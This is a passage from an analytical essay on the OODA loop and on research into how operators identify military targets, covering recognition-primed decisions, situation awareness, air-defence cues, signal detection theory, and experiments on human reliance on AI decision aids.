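One remedy is to make smaller claims. Rao, in *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, recommends drawing the loop for a particular situation and including an arrow only where significant information is flowing. Suppose a tired operator at the end of a shift is said to rely on the software's label and no longer use the picture. The drawing would then have an arrow to her orientation from the label but none from the picture. An experimenter could keep the labels the same and swap some of the pictures, so that a "launcher" label appears beside an obvious milk tanker. If she starts rejecting those labels, the drawing is wrong. This experiment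 tests a claim about one operator but does not test Boyd's general sketch.

### Three standards for a model

Much of the dispute persists because the two sides want different things from the loop. It could serve as a useful metaphor, a functional description or a model of mental processes, and evidence against it in one role may be irrelevant to another.

A *metaphor* only has to help people notice what they would otherwise miss, without misleading them too often. Johnson, who writes about AI in command, treats the loop this way, calling it a "metaphorical decision-making cycle". Officers can use it to remember that the enemy is also interpreting events and can be wrong. Storr's 36 hours are a weak objection to the loop as a metaphor, because a metaphor need not match every detail of what it describes. It is fairer to ask whether another metaphor would serve better. For identification, it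 is risky to start from the image of "an opponent with a loop of his own", because the man in the truck may not be an opponent.

A *functional description* lists what a person, an army or a program has to do to act well, and leaves open how they do it. For example, "a heart pumps blood" also fits a mechanical heart. Richards usually seems to want the loop to be this kind of description. In *Boyd's OODA "Loop"*, Richards (2022) says that the loop is not "a model of decision making" and simply requires people to make decisions, link them to actions and keep learning. In his earlier article, he accepts any loop that does what the sketch does.

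The order of the stages matters little for target identification, but a missing function is a serious fault, so Brehmer's criticism is the most damaging. A team that identifies targets needs a purpose, a way of weighing the two kinds of error, and a rule for when it has enough evidence. Boyd's sketch has none of these. They can be added without settling any question about psychology, which is roughly what Brehmer did by adding the mission and what Rousseau and Breton did by adding controls.

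A *model of mental processes* has to describe what goes on in someone's head in enough detail to predict what they will do. Bryant applies this standard when he asks for a theory that is "highly predictive" of how people will think and act in a specific situation. Richards replies that the loop was never meant as a model of decision making. This reply is not decisive, because Boyd's admirers, including Richards, use the loop to make claims about the mind, and evidence about the mind can count against those claims. Richards treats orientation as the mental models with which people predict the effects of their actions, and Lyle calls it "the center of human cognition". Dan tdaxp's *A History of the OODA Loop*, a contribution to an online discussion of Osinga's book, says the loop divides cognition into perception, implicit thought, explicit thought and behaviour.

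Neither Boyd's sketch nor Bryant's loop comes close to this standard, because neither specifies how strong any influence is or how long any step takes. Signal detection theory covers far less of an analyst's thinking but makes predictions that can fail. If an analyst calls 84 per cent of launchers and 16 per cent of lorries targets, her d′ is about 1.99. If her commander then tells her to be more careful and her false alarms fall to 2 per cent, the simple form of the theory predicts that her hits will fall to about 47 per cent. If she still finds 80 per cent of the launchers, either she has become better at telling them from lorries or the theory's assumptions are wrong for this task. Boyd's sketch includes the commander's warning as new information, but it cannot be used to calculate how many launchers she will miss.

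## How do trained operators identify targets?

Much of the field evidence comes from American warships fitted with Aegis, a system that links radar to missiles. Officers in the combat information center, the room that holds the screens, judge whether an approaching aircraft is an airliner, a friend or an attacker. They seldom see the aircraft and work mainly from radar tracks, coded replies and intelligence reports.

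For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about problems they had met at sea. They used the critical decision method, which Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) describe in *FOCUS* as four passes over one incident. The interviewer and the officer pick a difficult case, put its events on a timeline, and go back over each decision to find out what the officer noticed and considered. The interviewer then asks what a less experienced person might have done. The interviews produced accounts of 14 incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was happening and the rest about what to do.

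George Kaempf, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published a fuller analysis in 1996, and Klein (1997) gives the breakdown in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*. In 87 per cent of the 103 assessments, officers matched features, comparing what they saw with the known features of a type of aircraft or event. In 12 per cent, they built a story to explain the evidence. One officer explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic course by supposing it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Though rare, these stories were the key part of the decision in several incidents.

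Officers compared options in only 4 per cent of 78 decisions about what to do. In another 18 per cent they imagined how the action would turn out, and they made the remaining 78 per cent without deliberate evaluation.

The four-step loop would not lead anyone to expect this, because it makes deciding a separate stage. Klein counts recognising the situation as a decision, since another officer might have acted differently, but that leaves almost nothing in the separate stage. Boyd's sketch fits much better, because an officer who knows what to do as soon as he knows what he is facing is following its path of implicit guidance and control. Boyd deserves credit for making this path central to his model, though Klein had proposed his own model in 1985, ten years before the sketch. The sketch also doesn't indicate how common such decisions are, so it would have fitted a figure of 20 per cent as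 easily as 78.

The percentages are based on what officers remembered, and they might not have remembered a comparison that took two seconds. More importantly for identification, the percentages measure how often officers used each method, not how often they were right. An officer who matched features but mistook an airliner for a fighter would still be counted in the 87 per cent.

### Klein's recognition-primed decision model

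Klein's research belongs to *naturalistic decision making*, the study of how people use experience to make decisions in real settings. His model began with a study of fire commanders, in which he and two colleagues examined 156 decision points from more than 30 incidents. The commanders had made over 80 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute. They reported that they had not compared any options, although the researchers had expected them to compare at least two.

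In the model, a naval officer who sees a new radar track goes through up to three steps:

1. He asks, usually without noticing that he is asking, whether the situation is typical of something he knows. If it is, he also knows what to expect next, which cues matter, what goals are reasonable and what people normally do about it. In the simplest case he then acts.
2. If the situation is unclear, or something violates his expectations, he diagnoses it by matching features or building a story.
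3. If he has doubts about the action, he imagines carrying it out. He adopts it if it works, repairs it if it nearly works, and otherwise turns to the next most typical action.

The model's central claim is that an experienced person's first idea is usually good enough. Klein and his colleagues tested this with 16 chess players, who thought aloud over four positions. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them about 16 per cent of the time. The players' first idea was one of these moves in 41 of 64 cases, or 64 per cent. In an earlier study, cutting the time for each move from about 2.6 minutes to six seconds raised the blunder rate from 11 to 25 per cent among middling players, but left it almost unchanged among experts.

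Chess players have easier conditions than operators identifying targets, though. They see the whole board, their opponents cannot disguise pieces, and they find out whether they won. In a simulation closer to target identification, electronic warfare technicians, who work out what is emitting a radar signal, compared options in only two of their 38 decisions. In another experiment that Klein reports, researchers trained some officers to scan every relevant item and review it all before deciding. These officers did worse than those who looked only at what they needed.

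The model predicts that an experienced operator will settle quickly on one identity and reconsider it only if something looks wrong. She would therefore be most likely to misidentify a target that closely resembles a familiar type. The sketch implies the same, since it includes previous experience in orientation. The four-step loop leaves out experience, so it gives no reason to expect an expert and a novice to differ.

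The model is harder to apply to identifying a target than to choosing an action. A fire commander may have several good ways to stop a fire, so it is sensible to choose the first one that works. But an aircraft either is an airliner or isn't, and the first identity that seems to fit may just be the first that nothing has yet contradicted.

Critics have found other limits. *Choice and consequence*, a study based on interviews with members of the US armed forces, argues that many critical incidents have no precedent for anyone to recognise. Shattuck and Miller object that naturalistic research has concentrated on people and has not emphasised the technology they use. In 1997 Klein did list "pre-processed data" and passive handling of data among the ways information systems might stop experts from using their skill, but only as hypotheses. He also accepts that the model leaves out memory, attention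 and the pressures of a team or organisation.

He also limits where the model applies. Recognition suits experienced people who have little time and face changing conditions. Comparing options makes more sense when people have plenty of time, must find the best answer or must justify it to others. By that standard, checking a listed site days before a strike calls for deliberate analysis, even if the same officer rightly trusts recognition when a missile is approaching the ship.

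### Endsley's three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. At the first level, an operator perceives the relevant facts, such as that a track is at 3,000 feet and closing at 400 knots. At the second, the operator understands what those facts mean together, for instance that nothing about the track looks like scheduled traffic. At the third, the operator projects what will happen, such as that the aircraft will come within missile range in two minutes.

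An investigator can use the levels to sort mistakes. If the operator misread the aircraft's speed, her understanding and projection would probably be wrong as well. If she read every figure correctly and still took an airliner for a fighter, the error began at the second level, understanding, and a clearer display of speed would not have helped. The account therefore predicts that operators with better awareness will identify targets more accurately.

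That prediction is hard to check because situation awareness is hard to measure. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, group it with workload, trust and boredom as states that people understand generally but struggle to define precisely or measure directly. They call the status of such states "controversial" but find them useful in engineering.

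In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people, mostly students, to classify vessels on a simulated surveillance screen without machine advice. Each vessel had seven features, and the rule was to count the suspicious ones: up to two meant friendly, three or four uncertain, and five or more suspect. Participants classified about 81 per cent of the vessels correctly. But after each 12-minute scenario they also answered true-or-false questions about the situation, and on these they averaged between 57 and 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People may be able to apply a simple rule well with little awareness of the wider situation, or the questions may have tested memory more than awareness.

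Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, instead criticize Endsley's account for making perception too passive. They classify it as one in which data come in and the person then draws inferences from them. This criticism is only partly fair, since in Endsley's model, goals and expectations also direct attention.

The three levels follow the same order as the first half of the four-step loop. Wang and Pinto, who sort research on operators under the loop's four stages, put both understanding and prediction under "orient". Endsley separates the two, which is useful because an officer may know exactly what an aircraft is and still misjudge what it will do. Neither version of the loop makes that distinction, and neither would have led anyone to expect operators to classify targets well but answer questions about the situation poorly.

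### The data/frame account

Phillips and Battaglia, who worked at Klein's company, describe the company's alternative, the *data/frame* model. A frame is a story, map or script that a person uses to explain what is going on. People fit data into a frame, but the frame also determines what they look for and what they count as data. An officer who thinks a track is an airliner will consider its distance from the nearest air route important. If he thinks it is a lost helicopter, he may not look at the air routes.

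The model includes six activities. A person may *elaborate* a frame by adding to it, *question* it when something doesn't fit, or *preserve* it by explaining the misfit away. They may also *compare* two frames, *seek* a new one, or *reframe* by switching to it.

Phillips and Battaglia illustrate most of these with a student pilot, Joe, who flew alone across Ohio with a faulty directional gyroscope. The first town looked bigger than it should have, so he supposed it had grown since the map was made. The runway at the first airport was 20 or 30 degrees off, which didn't bother him. When a later runway was more than 45 degrees off, he began to wonder, but his instruments still showed him on course. Then he noticed trees below, where the map showed flat land, which in Ohio is usually farmed. He accepted that he was 30 to 40 miles east of his route only when he reached the Ohio River, whose bends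 he could not explain away.

Boyd's sketch fits Joe's flight better than the four-step loop does, because it shows existing beliefs shaping both what a person looks at and how he interprets it. In the four-step loop, Joe would observe first and interpret afterwards, and so correct himself when the town looked wrong. But Boyd's sketch does not separate questioning a belief from preserving it, a distinction that is crucial for identification. The data/frame model does separate them, but does not specify how large a misfit moves someone from preserving a belief to questioning it. Its users can describe why Joe ignored a 30-degree discrepancy and worried at 45, but they could not have predicted those responses.

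Sieck and colleagues propose that the first one or two important pieces of data act as anchors, which determine the frame a person adopts and what they look for next. If so, the same evidence in a different order should sometimes produce a different identification, a prediction that an experiment could contradict. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher cite experiments in which the order of presentation affected the judgements of Navy and Army air-defence officers. Neither version of the OODA loop leads to this prediction, because neither gives early evidence more weight than late evidence.

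Experienced people may act to learn more. In one incident, an Aegis commander who could not tell whether an aircraft was hostile locked his weapon sights on it. The pilot turned away, and the commander judged the aircraft hostile but not dangerous for the moment. Both versions of the loop allow for this, because action produces new observations in both, and Boyd's label "test" describes it exactly. The commander learned something about the danger but much less about whose aircraft it was, because a friendly fighter pilot might also turn away from a ship that seemed about to shoot, while an airliner, which carries no equipment to detect such a lock, would fly straight on.

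Klein's team compared six expert and six novice Army specialists in information operations as they read a series of reports from a simulated peacekeeping mission. Both groups drew the same kinds of inference, but the experts knew more, so they found more connections. They also questioned the quality of reports more often. The team also trained Marine lieutenants on simulated ambushes. Practice on one kind of trap did not help them anticipate another, even when the terrain and mission were the same. In a second set of scenarios, they improved when the test involved a trap they had practised.

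Boyd would have expected the experts' advantage, but the narrowness of the learning fits his ideas less well. He hoped that people could improve their general ability to take ideas apart and recombine them. The lieutenants showed no sign of a general skill, though there were only ten of them. If the result holds for identification, an analyst who has learned to spot decoy tanks may be no better at recognising a school.

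Attfield, Fields and Baber find the data/frame account economical but argue in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* that it needs elaboration in several ways. Sieck and colleagues refined the data/frame account partly by rereading old incident reports, including those from the Aegis study, so its fit with those incidents is not independent evidence for it.

### Which cues do air-defence crews use?

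The US Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress after two failures in the late 1980s. In one of them, the USS *Vincennes* mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat. Liebhaber and Feher summarise later studies of how crews rate the danger from an aircraft. The participants averaged about three and a half years of experience at sea in Aegis air defence.

The researchers identified 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them on any aircraft. They calculated each cue's weight from how often participants used it and how early. These six came out on top, in order:

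| Cue | What it tells the crew | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Which country the aircraft probably came from | Airliners and fighters may share an airfield |
| Friend-or-foe signal | Whether the aircraft sends a friendly or neutral code | Equipment can fail or be switched off |
| Intelligence report | What the crew has been warned about | The warning may concern another aircraft |
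| Altitude | Height, and whether the aircraft is climbing or descending | An airliner flies low after take-off |
| Distance from an air route | Whether it is where civil traffic flies | An attacker can follow an air route |
| Electronic emissions | What kind of radar it is using | A pilot can keep his radar off |

An aircraft's origin comes first, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not list it among the means of positive identification, most of which concern physical features or signals. Crews seem to start from the context and then check it against the aircraft's signals.

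Participants appeared to begin with a *template*, an idea of the aircraft's type, with a range of expected values for each cue. A template for an airliner might include an altitude above 20,000 feet. Participants checked the cues in a fairly fixed order, and the better an aircraft fitted the expected pattern, the lower they rated the threat.

Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched templates when a cue conflicted with the one they were using. In about 36 per cent of cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data by suggesting another cause for the odd reading or guessing what the pilot intended. They did change their threat ratings, often because of a single important cue rather than the overall pattern. So a crew that has identified an aircraft as an airliner may become more worried about it without reconsidering the identification.

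The four-step loop would not have predicted this, because in that model each new observation leads to a fresh orientation. The sketch is consistent with what happened, but it would have been equally consistent with crews switching templates at once. Joe's flight is a closer match, because he also fitted several conflicting observations into his idea of where he was before he gave it up. The two cases suggest that although experts are more willing to question a report, they are not necessarily more willing to abandon the explanation they already have.

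Liebhaber and Feher turned these findings into an algorithm that rates threats from 1 to 7. It always checks the six main cues and stops if all of them fall within the expected range. Otherwise it continues through the remaining cues until the fit to the expected ranges is complete or no cues are left. Each value raises or lowers the rating. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2, while 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, so the two sets of ratings shared about half of their variation.

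This account is far more specific than either version of the loop. If crews stop after six satisfactory cues, an attacker who takes off from a shared airfield and flies along an air route at an airliner's height may never receive a closer look. The correlation shows that the algorithm rates aircraft roughly as experts do, but it doesn't establish that the experts are right. Nor does a high threat rating establish that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft whose radio has failed may look threatening.

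### One good cue or several?

David Bryant, who proposed an alternative to Boyd's loop that starts from the commander's plan, also ran experiments on telling friend from foe. Bryant (2009), in *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification*, taught people to classify targets from cues that were only partly reliable. He then showed them targets on which different rules gave different answers. One rule uses only the most reliable cue. Another, based on Bayes' theorem, combines all the cues, weighting each by how strongly it points to friend or foe.

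Suppose friends and foes are equally common, and a soldier's uniform is four times as likely on a foe as on a friend. His helmet, weapon and pack are each twice as likely on a friend. Someone who uses only the uniform would identify him as a foe. But if the cues are independent, the other three together favor a friend by 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2), while the uniform favors a foe by 4 to 1, so the soldier is twice as likely to be a friend.

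Substantial numbers of participants used each rule. Whether they saw pictures or read descriptions made no significant difference, and shortening the time they had to look at the pictures made no difference either. In a follow-up, *Combat Identification Decision Making* (Bryant, 2010) found that giving people a second task did not change the proportions using each rule.

The set of targets made a very large difference. In one set the uniform was the most reliable cue, and in the other it was the helmet, which stood out less. Bryant suggests that when the best cue is conspicuous, or people already associate it with friend and foe, they quickly notice its value and rely on it alone. Without such a cue, they tend to look at all the cues. He had not expected the effect and left the explanation for further research.

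Neither version of the loop contains a rule for combining cues, so neither would have predicted how people divided between the two methods. The sketch does partly explain the effect of conspicuous cues. If people already think of uniforms as the way to tell friend from foe, their orientation directs them to the uniform. For designers, the risk is that a display that highlights one cue may lead operators to use that cue alone, which helps only if it is the best one.

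### Does expectation change what people see?

Joe's case shows how easily people confuse an expectation's effect on what someone sees with its effect on how they interpret it. Joe saw that the runway pointed the wrong way, but his expectation changed what he took that to mean. An analyst who notices a milk tank on a "launcher" and decides it must be camouflage makes the same kind of mistake, and a sharper image will not correct it.

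Expectation can also change how readily people report something. In the experiments in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, participants looked for a faint striped pattern in visual noise while imagining stripes. When the imagined pattern matched the one they were looking for, they more readily said that it was there, which in signal detection terms means their criterion fell. The effect did not depend on how likely they thought the pattern was, so picturing a launcher while searching for one might influence even an analyst who knows that launchers are rare. Drone video is very different from stripes in noise, however, so the effect may not be as large there.

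People may also fail to report what they were not looking for. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who said they had not noticed an unexpected object while attending to something else could still guess its colour, shape or position better than chance. Some apparent blindness is therefore reluctance to report a vague impression. A supervisor who asks "Did you see any civilians?" may get a "no" from an analyst who would do better than chance if asked which side of the road the civilians were on.

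Boyd's sketch, unlike the four-step loop, suggests that prior beliefs affect what people report. But it does not distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion, which require different remedies. An analyst looking in the wrong place needs a reason to look elsewhere. One who sees the evidence but reports too readily needs a stricter standard, and one who explains the evidence away needs another explanation to compare with their own.

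## Does a machine's advice make operators more accurate?

On average, people make better judgements with a decision aid than they do alone, but worse ones than the person or the aid would make alone, whichever is better. Suppose an analyst labels 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, the aid alone labels 90 correctly, and the two together label 85 correctly. Together they are more accurate than the analyst but less accurate than the aid, so researchers can report a gain or a loss depending on which comparison they choose.

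*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes two ways of using advice badly. Automation bias leads to *misuse*, which means acting on advice uncritically. *Disuse* means ignoring advice or giving it too little weight, and may come from *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to prefer one's own judgement even when the machine's has proved better. Dzindolet and colleagues studied both misuse and disuse in 2001 with aids that gave a yes-or-no answer. The newest military experiments mostly measure reliance, or how closely an operator's answers follow the aid. Reliance is easier to measure than accuracy.

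### Cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. The cadets identified the aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

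In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice about half as often as the public did (3.9 per cent of rounds against 9.0 per cent). Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

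Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap between the cadets and the public. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The public also averaged 52 per cent in the practice rounds, which is close to guessing, while the cadets averaged 77 per cent, so the public had more reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of ability.

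The same experiment probably greatly overstates disuse in reporting that both groups "rejected correct advice" in about 45 per cent of rounds. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it. They say they kept only rounds in which the AI's advice differed from the person's answer, but their 516 cadet rounds roughly match the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). If they did include all of those rounds, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it was counted as having rejected correct advice. The AI was right in about half of the rounds and most cadets could do the task, so such cases could account for most of the 45 per cent.

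The adviser's test record had a clearer effect than whether it was an AI or a human, which made no significant difference. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they believed it was still in testing. They gained nothing by listening more to the "tested" adviser, because it was wrong just as often, although it is sensible in general to give a tested adviser more weight. Because the advice was right only half the time, the experiment could show how people respond to bad advice but not how much good advice helps.

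The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare*, a study described in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias many people fear in such work. Explanations of the AI's output reduced the aversion.

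Officers can show this kind of aversion without being mistaken about the target's identity. An officer may fully accept that a militia commander is inside a crowded building but turn down the strike because the harm would be too great. Making officers less averse is an improvement only where the recommendations are right. If explanations make them accept good and bad recommendations equally often, the explanations have shifted their criterion without changing their sensitivity (d′).

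### When people cannot check the advice

The 702 members of the public came from a survey in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected a little knowledge of AI to be worse than none, and the results supported this. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

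This curve would help in choosing and training operators if it held up. But only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the curve's upper end depends heavily on people who said they were familiar with AI or used it. When Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the younger public, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far heavier reliance on the machine's advice. In their simulated drone mission, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.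 The robot disagreed at random in half of the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text.

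Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is a little hard on the participants. They began unsure, with confidence of about 55 out of 100, and those who gave way to the robot were less confident than those who held firm. Nobody told them whether they had been right, so their only clue that the robot was useless was how often it disagreed with them. If a participant was right 72 per cent of the time, a reliable robot would have agreed with them in about 70 per cent of rounds. This one agreed in 50 per cent. Over twelve rounds, that is a difference between eight agreements and six, which few people would notice.

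The large difference from the cadets may be due more to the task than to the people. In the easier rounds, a cadet could match the wing and tail against a guide and see that the adviser was wrong. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. An operator who gets a label on a map but no video is in much the same position. However, Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers or police.

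### Experts at their own work

Apart from the cadets and the Israeli personnel, nearly all the participants so far were students or ordinary adults. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports an experiment in which certified airport screeners and novices searched X-ray images of bags, some with a diagnostic aid and some without. The screeners' d′ averaged 2.31 and the novices' 1.32. The aid clearly helped the novices but made no measurable difference to the screeners' detection. The difference between those two effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it would be rash to conclude that aids never help experts. Still, an aid that helps students may do little for trained operators.

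Experts also seem less prone to automation bias when they do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments that did and did not find the bias. In five that found it, paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four others that gave experts suitable tasks found none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice. That is plausible, but the experts differed from the online workers in knowledge as well as motive. An officer who has to approve forty labels before the end of a shift may also have little incentive to check them.

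There is even less evidence about operators using real systems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that about a third of the studies simulated the AI instead of building one, and many used lay people as participants. Defense One (2026) found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was monitoring how its AI tools affect the people who use them.

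### Why most alerts can be false

Laboratory tasks often make targets as common as non-targets. In the field, hostile objects may be rare, so a larger share of alerts would be false. If 20 of 1,000 objects are hostile, an aid that flags 95 per cent of the hostile ones and 5 per cent of the others would flag 19 hostile objects and 49 others.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
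| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alerts are right, which gives the aid a *positive predictive value* of 28 per cent. The aid is good, with a d′ of about 3.3. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which a weaker alarm, with a d′ of 2.6, was right in 90 per cent of its alerts because half of the products it inspected were faulty. When there is nothing to find, as in some searches for sea mines, every alert is false.

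An operator who rejects most of this aid's alerts is therefore not showing algorithm aversion. She is right to reject most of them, provided she picks the right ones. Bartlett and McCarley give a rule for how much evidence of her own she should require after hearing from the aid, if both kinds of error are equally bad:

β = [1 − p(target given the advice)] / p(target given the advice)

For her to say "hostile", her own evidence must be at least β times more likely if the object is hostile than if it is not. Without any advice, β is 980/20, or 49. After an alert it falls to 49/19, or about 2.6, and if the aid gives no alert it rises to 931. An alert should therefore make her much readier to say "hostile", but she still needs some evidence of her own. If she considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, she should multiply these figures by ten, which makes β about 26 after an alert.

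Suppose an analyst recognises 84 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly calls 16 per cent of harmless ones hostile. If she checks all 68 alerts, she confirms about 16 hostile objects and 8 harmless ones, so two thirds of her confirmations are right, compared with 28 per cent of the alerts. This assumes that she finds the false alerts as easy to recognise as other harmless objects. But these are the objects that the software misclassified as hostile, perhaps farm trucks carrying long pipes. If she also calls half of them hostile, she confirms 16 hostile objects and about 25 harmless ones, and only two in five of her confirmations are right.

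### The best a team could do

Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on how well the analyst and the aid can perform together. Let *a* be the analyst's d′ and *b* the aid's. Each one's evidence about a vehicle consists of a real signal and noise, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the analyst's noise and the aid's. It is zero if they err independently, and positive if the same smoke or plywood decoy tends to mislead both.

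An ideal team adds the two pieces of evidence together, giving the analyst's a weight proportional to *a* − ρ*b* and the aid's a weight proportional to *b* − ρ*a*. Its sensitivity is then

d′² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

With *a* = 1.5, *b* = 2.0 and independent errors, d′² = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, so the team's d′ is 2.5. With ρ = 0.5, d′² = (6.25 − 3)/0.75 ≈ 4.33, and the team's d′ falls to about 2.08. The last column below assumes that half of the vehicles are targets and that nobody is biased towards either answer.

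| | Analyst's weight, if the aid's is 1 | d′ | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | – | 1.50 | 77% |
| Aid alone | – | 2.00 | 84% |
| Team, ρ = 0 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 89% |
| Team, ρ = 0.25 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 87% |
| Team, ρ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 85% |
| Team, ρ = 0.75 | 0 | 2.00 | 84% |

At ρ = 0.75 the analyst adds nothing to the aid's accuracy, although she is right 77 per cent of the time when she works alone. Above that value d′ rises again in the formula, because someone who knew the shared noise exactly could subtract it, but no operator could do this in practice. To make up for a correlation of 0.5, developers would have to raise the aid's d′ from 2.0 to about 2.5, which is the d′ the whole team would have had with independent errors.

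The formula assumes that the distributions are normal and equally wide, that the aid reports the strength of its evidence and not just a label, and that the operator knows *a*, *b* and ρ. Nobody knows those three numbers for a real targeting cell in wartime.

### What people achieve with an aid

Bartlett and McCarley compared people with this ideal under conditions that should have suited them. Students in Australia, about 40 in each of three experiments, looked at pictures made of orange and blue dots and judged which colour was more common. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93 per cent of the time. The students knew this figure and found out after every picture whether they had been right. The aid drew its evidence separately from the dots, so its errors were independent of the students'.

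In the first experiment, the students' hit rate rose from 82 to 90 per cent with the aid, and their false-alarm rate fell from 14 to 10 per cent. Assuming the colours were equally common, their accuracy rose from about 84 to 90 per cent. Someone who copied the aid every time would have scored 93 per cent, and an ideal team about 96. In d′, the students gained 0.48, about a third of the possible improvement, and remained 1.06 short of the ideal. Adding a points system in the third experiment made little difference.

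The students became readier to say "orange" when the aid's advice was "orange" and less ready when it was "blue", as they should have, but they moved their criterion too little. Bartlett and McCarley note that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found the same in 2009 with an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. The students relied on the aid too little, which is called disuse, even though they had been told in figures how good it was. Of the strategies that Bartlett and McCarley tested, deferring to the aid at random in 93 per cent of cases came closest to the students' sensitivity. But that strategy would have produced much bigger shifts in criterion, so the researchers could not establish what the students were doing.

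Dot pictures are very different from trucks, but people checking faces against photographs make no better use of a machine's advice. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports highly inefficient teamwork between people and the aid, and notes that earlier experiments found the same in visual search and target detection. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, most participants matched faces more accurately with an aid, but the average participant's interventions tended to make the results less accurate than the aid alone. Participants who had the highest opinion of the aid performed best with it. Training operators to be suspicious of software could therefore make them less accurate if the software is better than they are.

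Efficiency can mislead as a measure. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people came close to ideal performance with an aid that was barely better than chance and fell far below it with a reliable one. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) explains that the ideal strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, which people can do. In that research, people still had a higher d′ with aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time than with one that was right 60 per cent.

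The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly a number of standard deviations. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23. For choices among fixed options, such as identifying a target, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27.

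Much depended on which partner was better. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (+0.46). Where the AI was better, the team fell short of it (−0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

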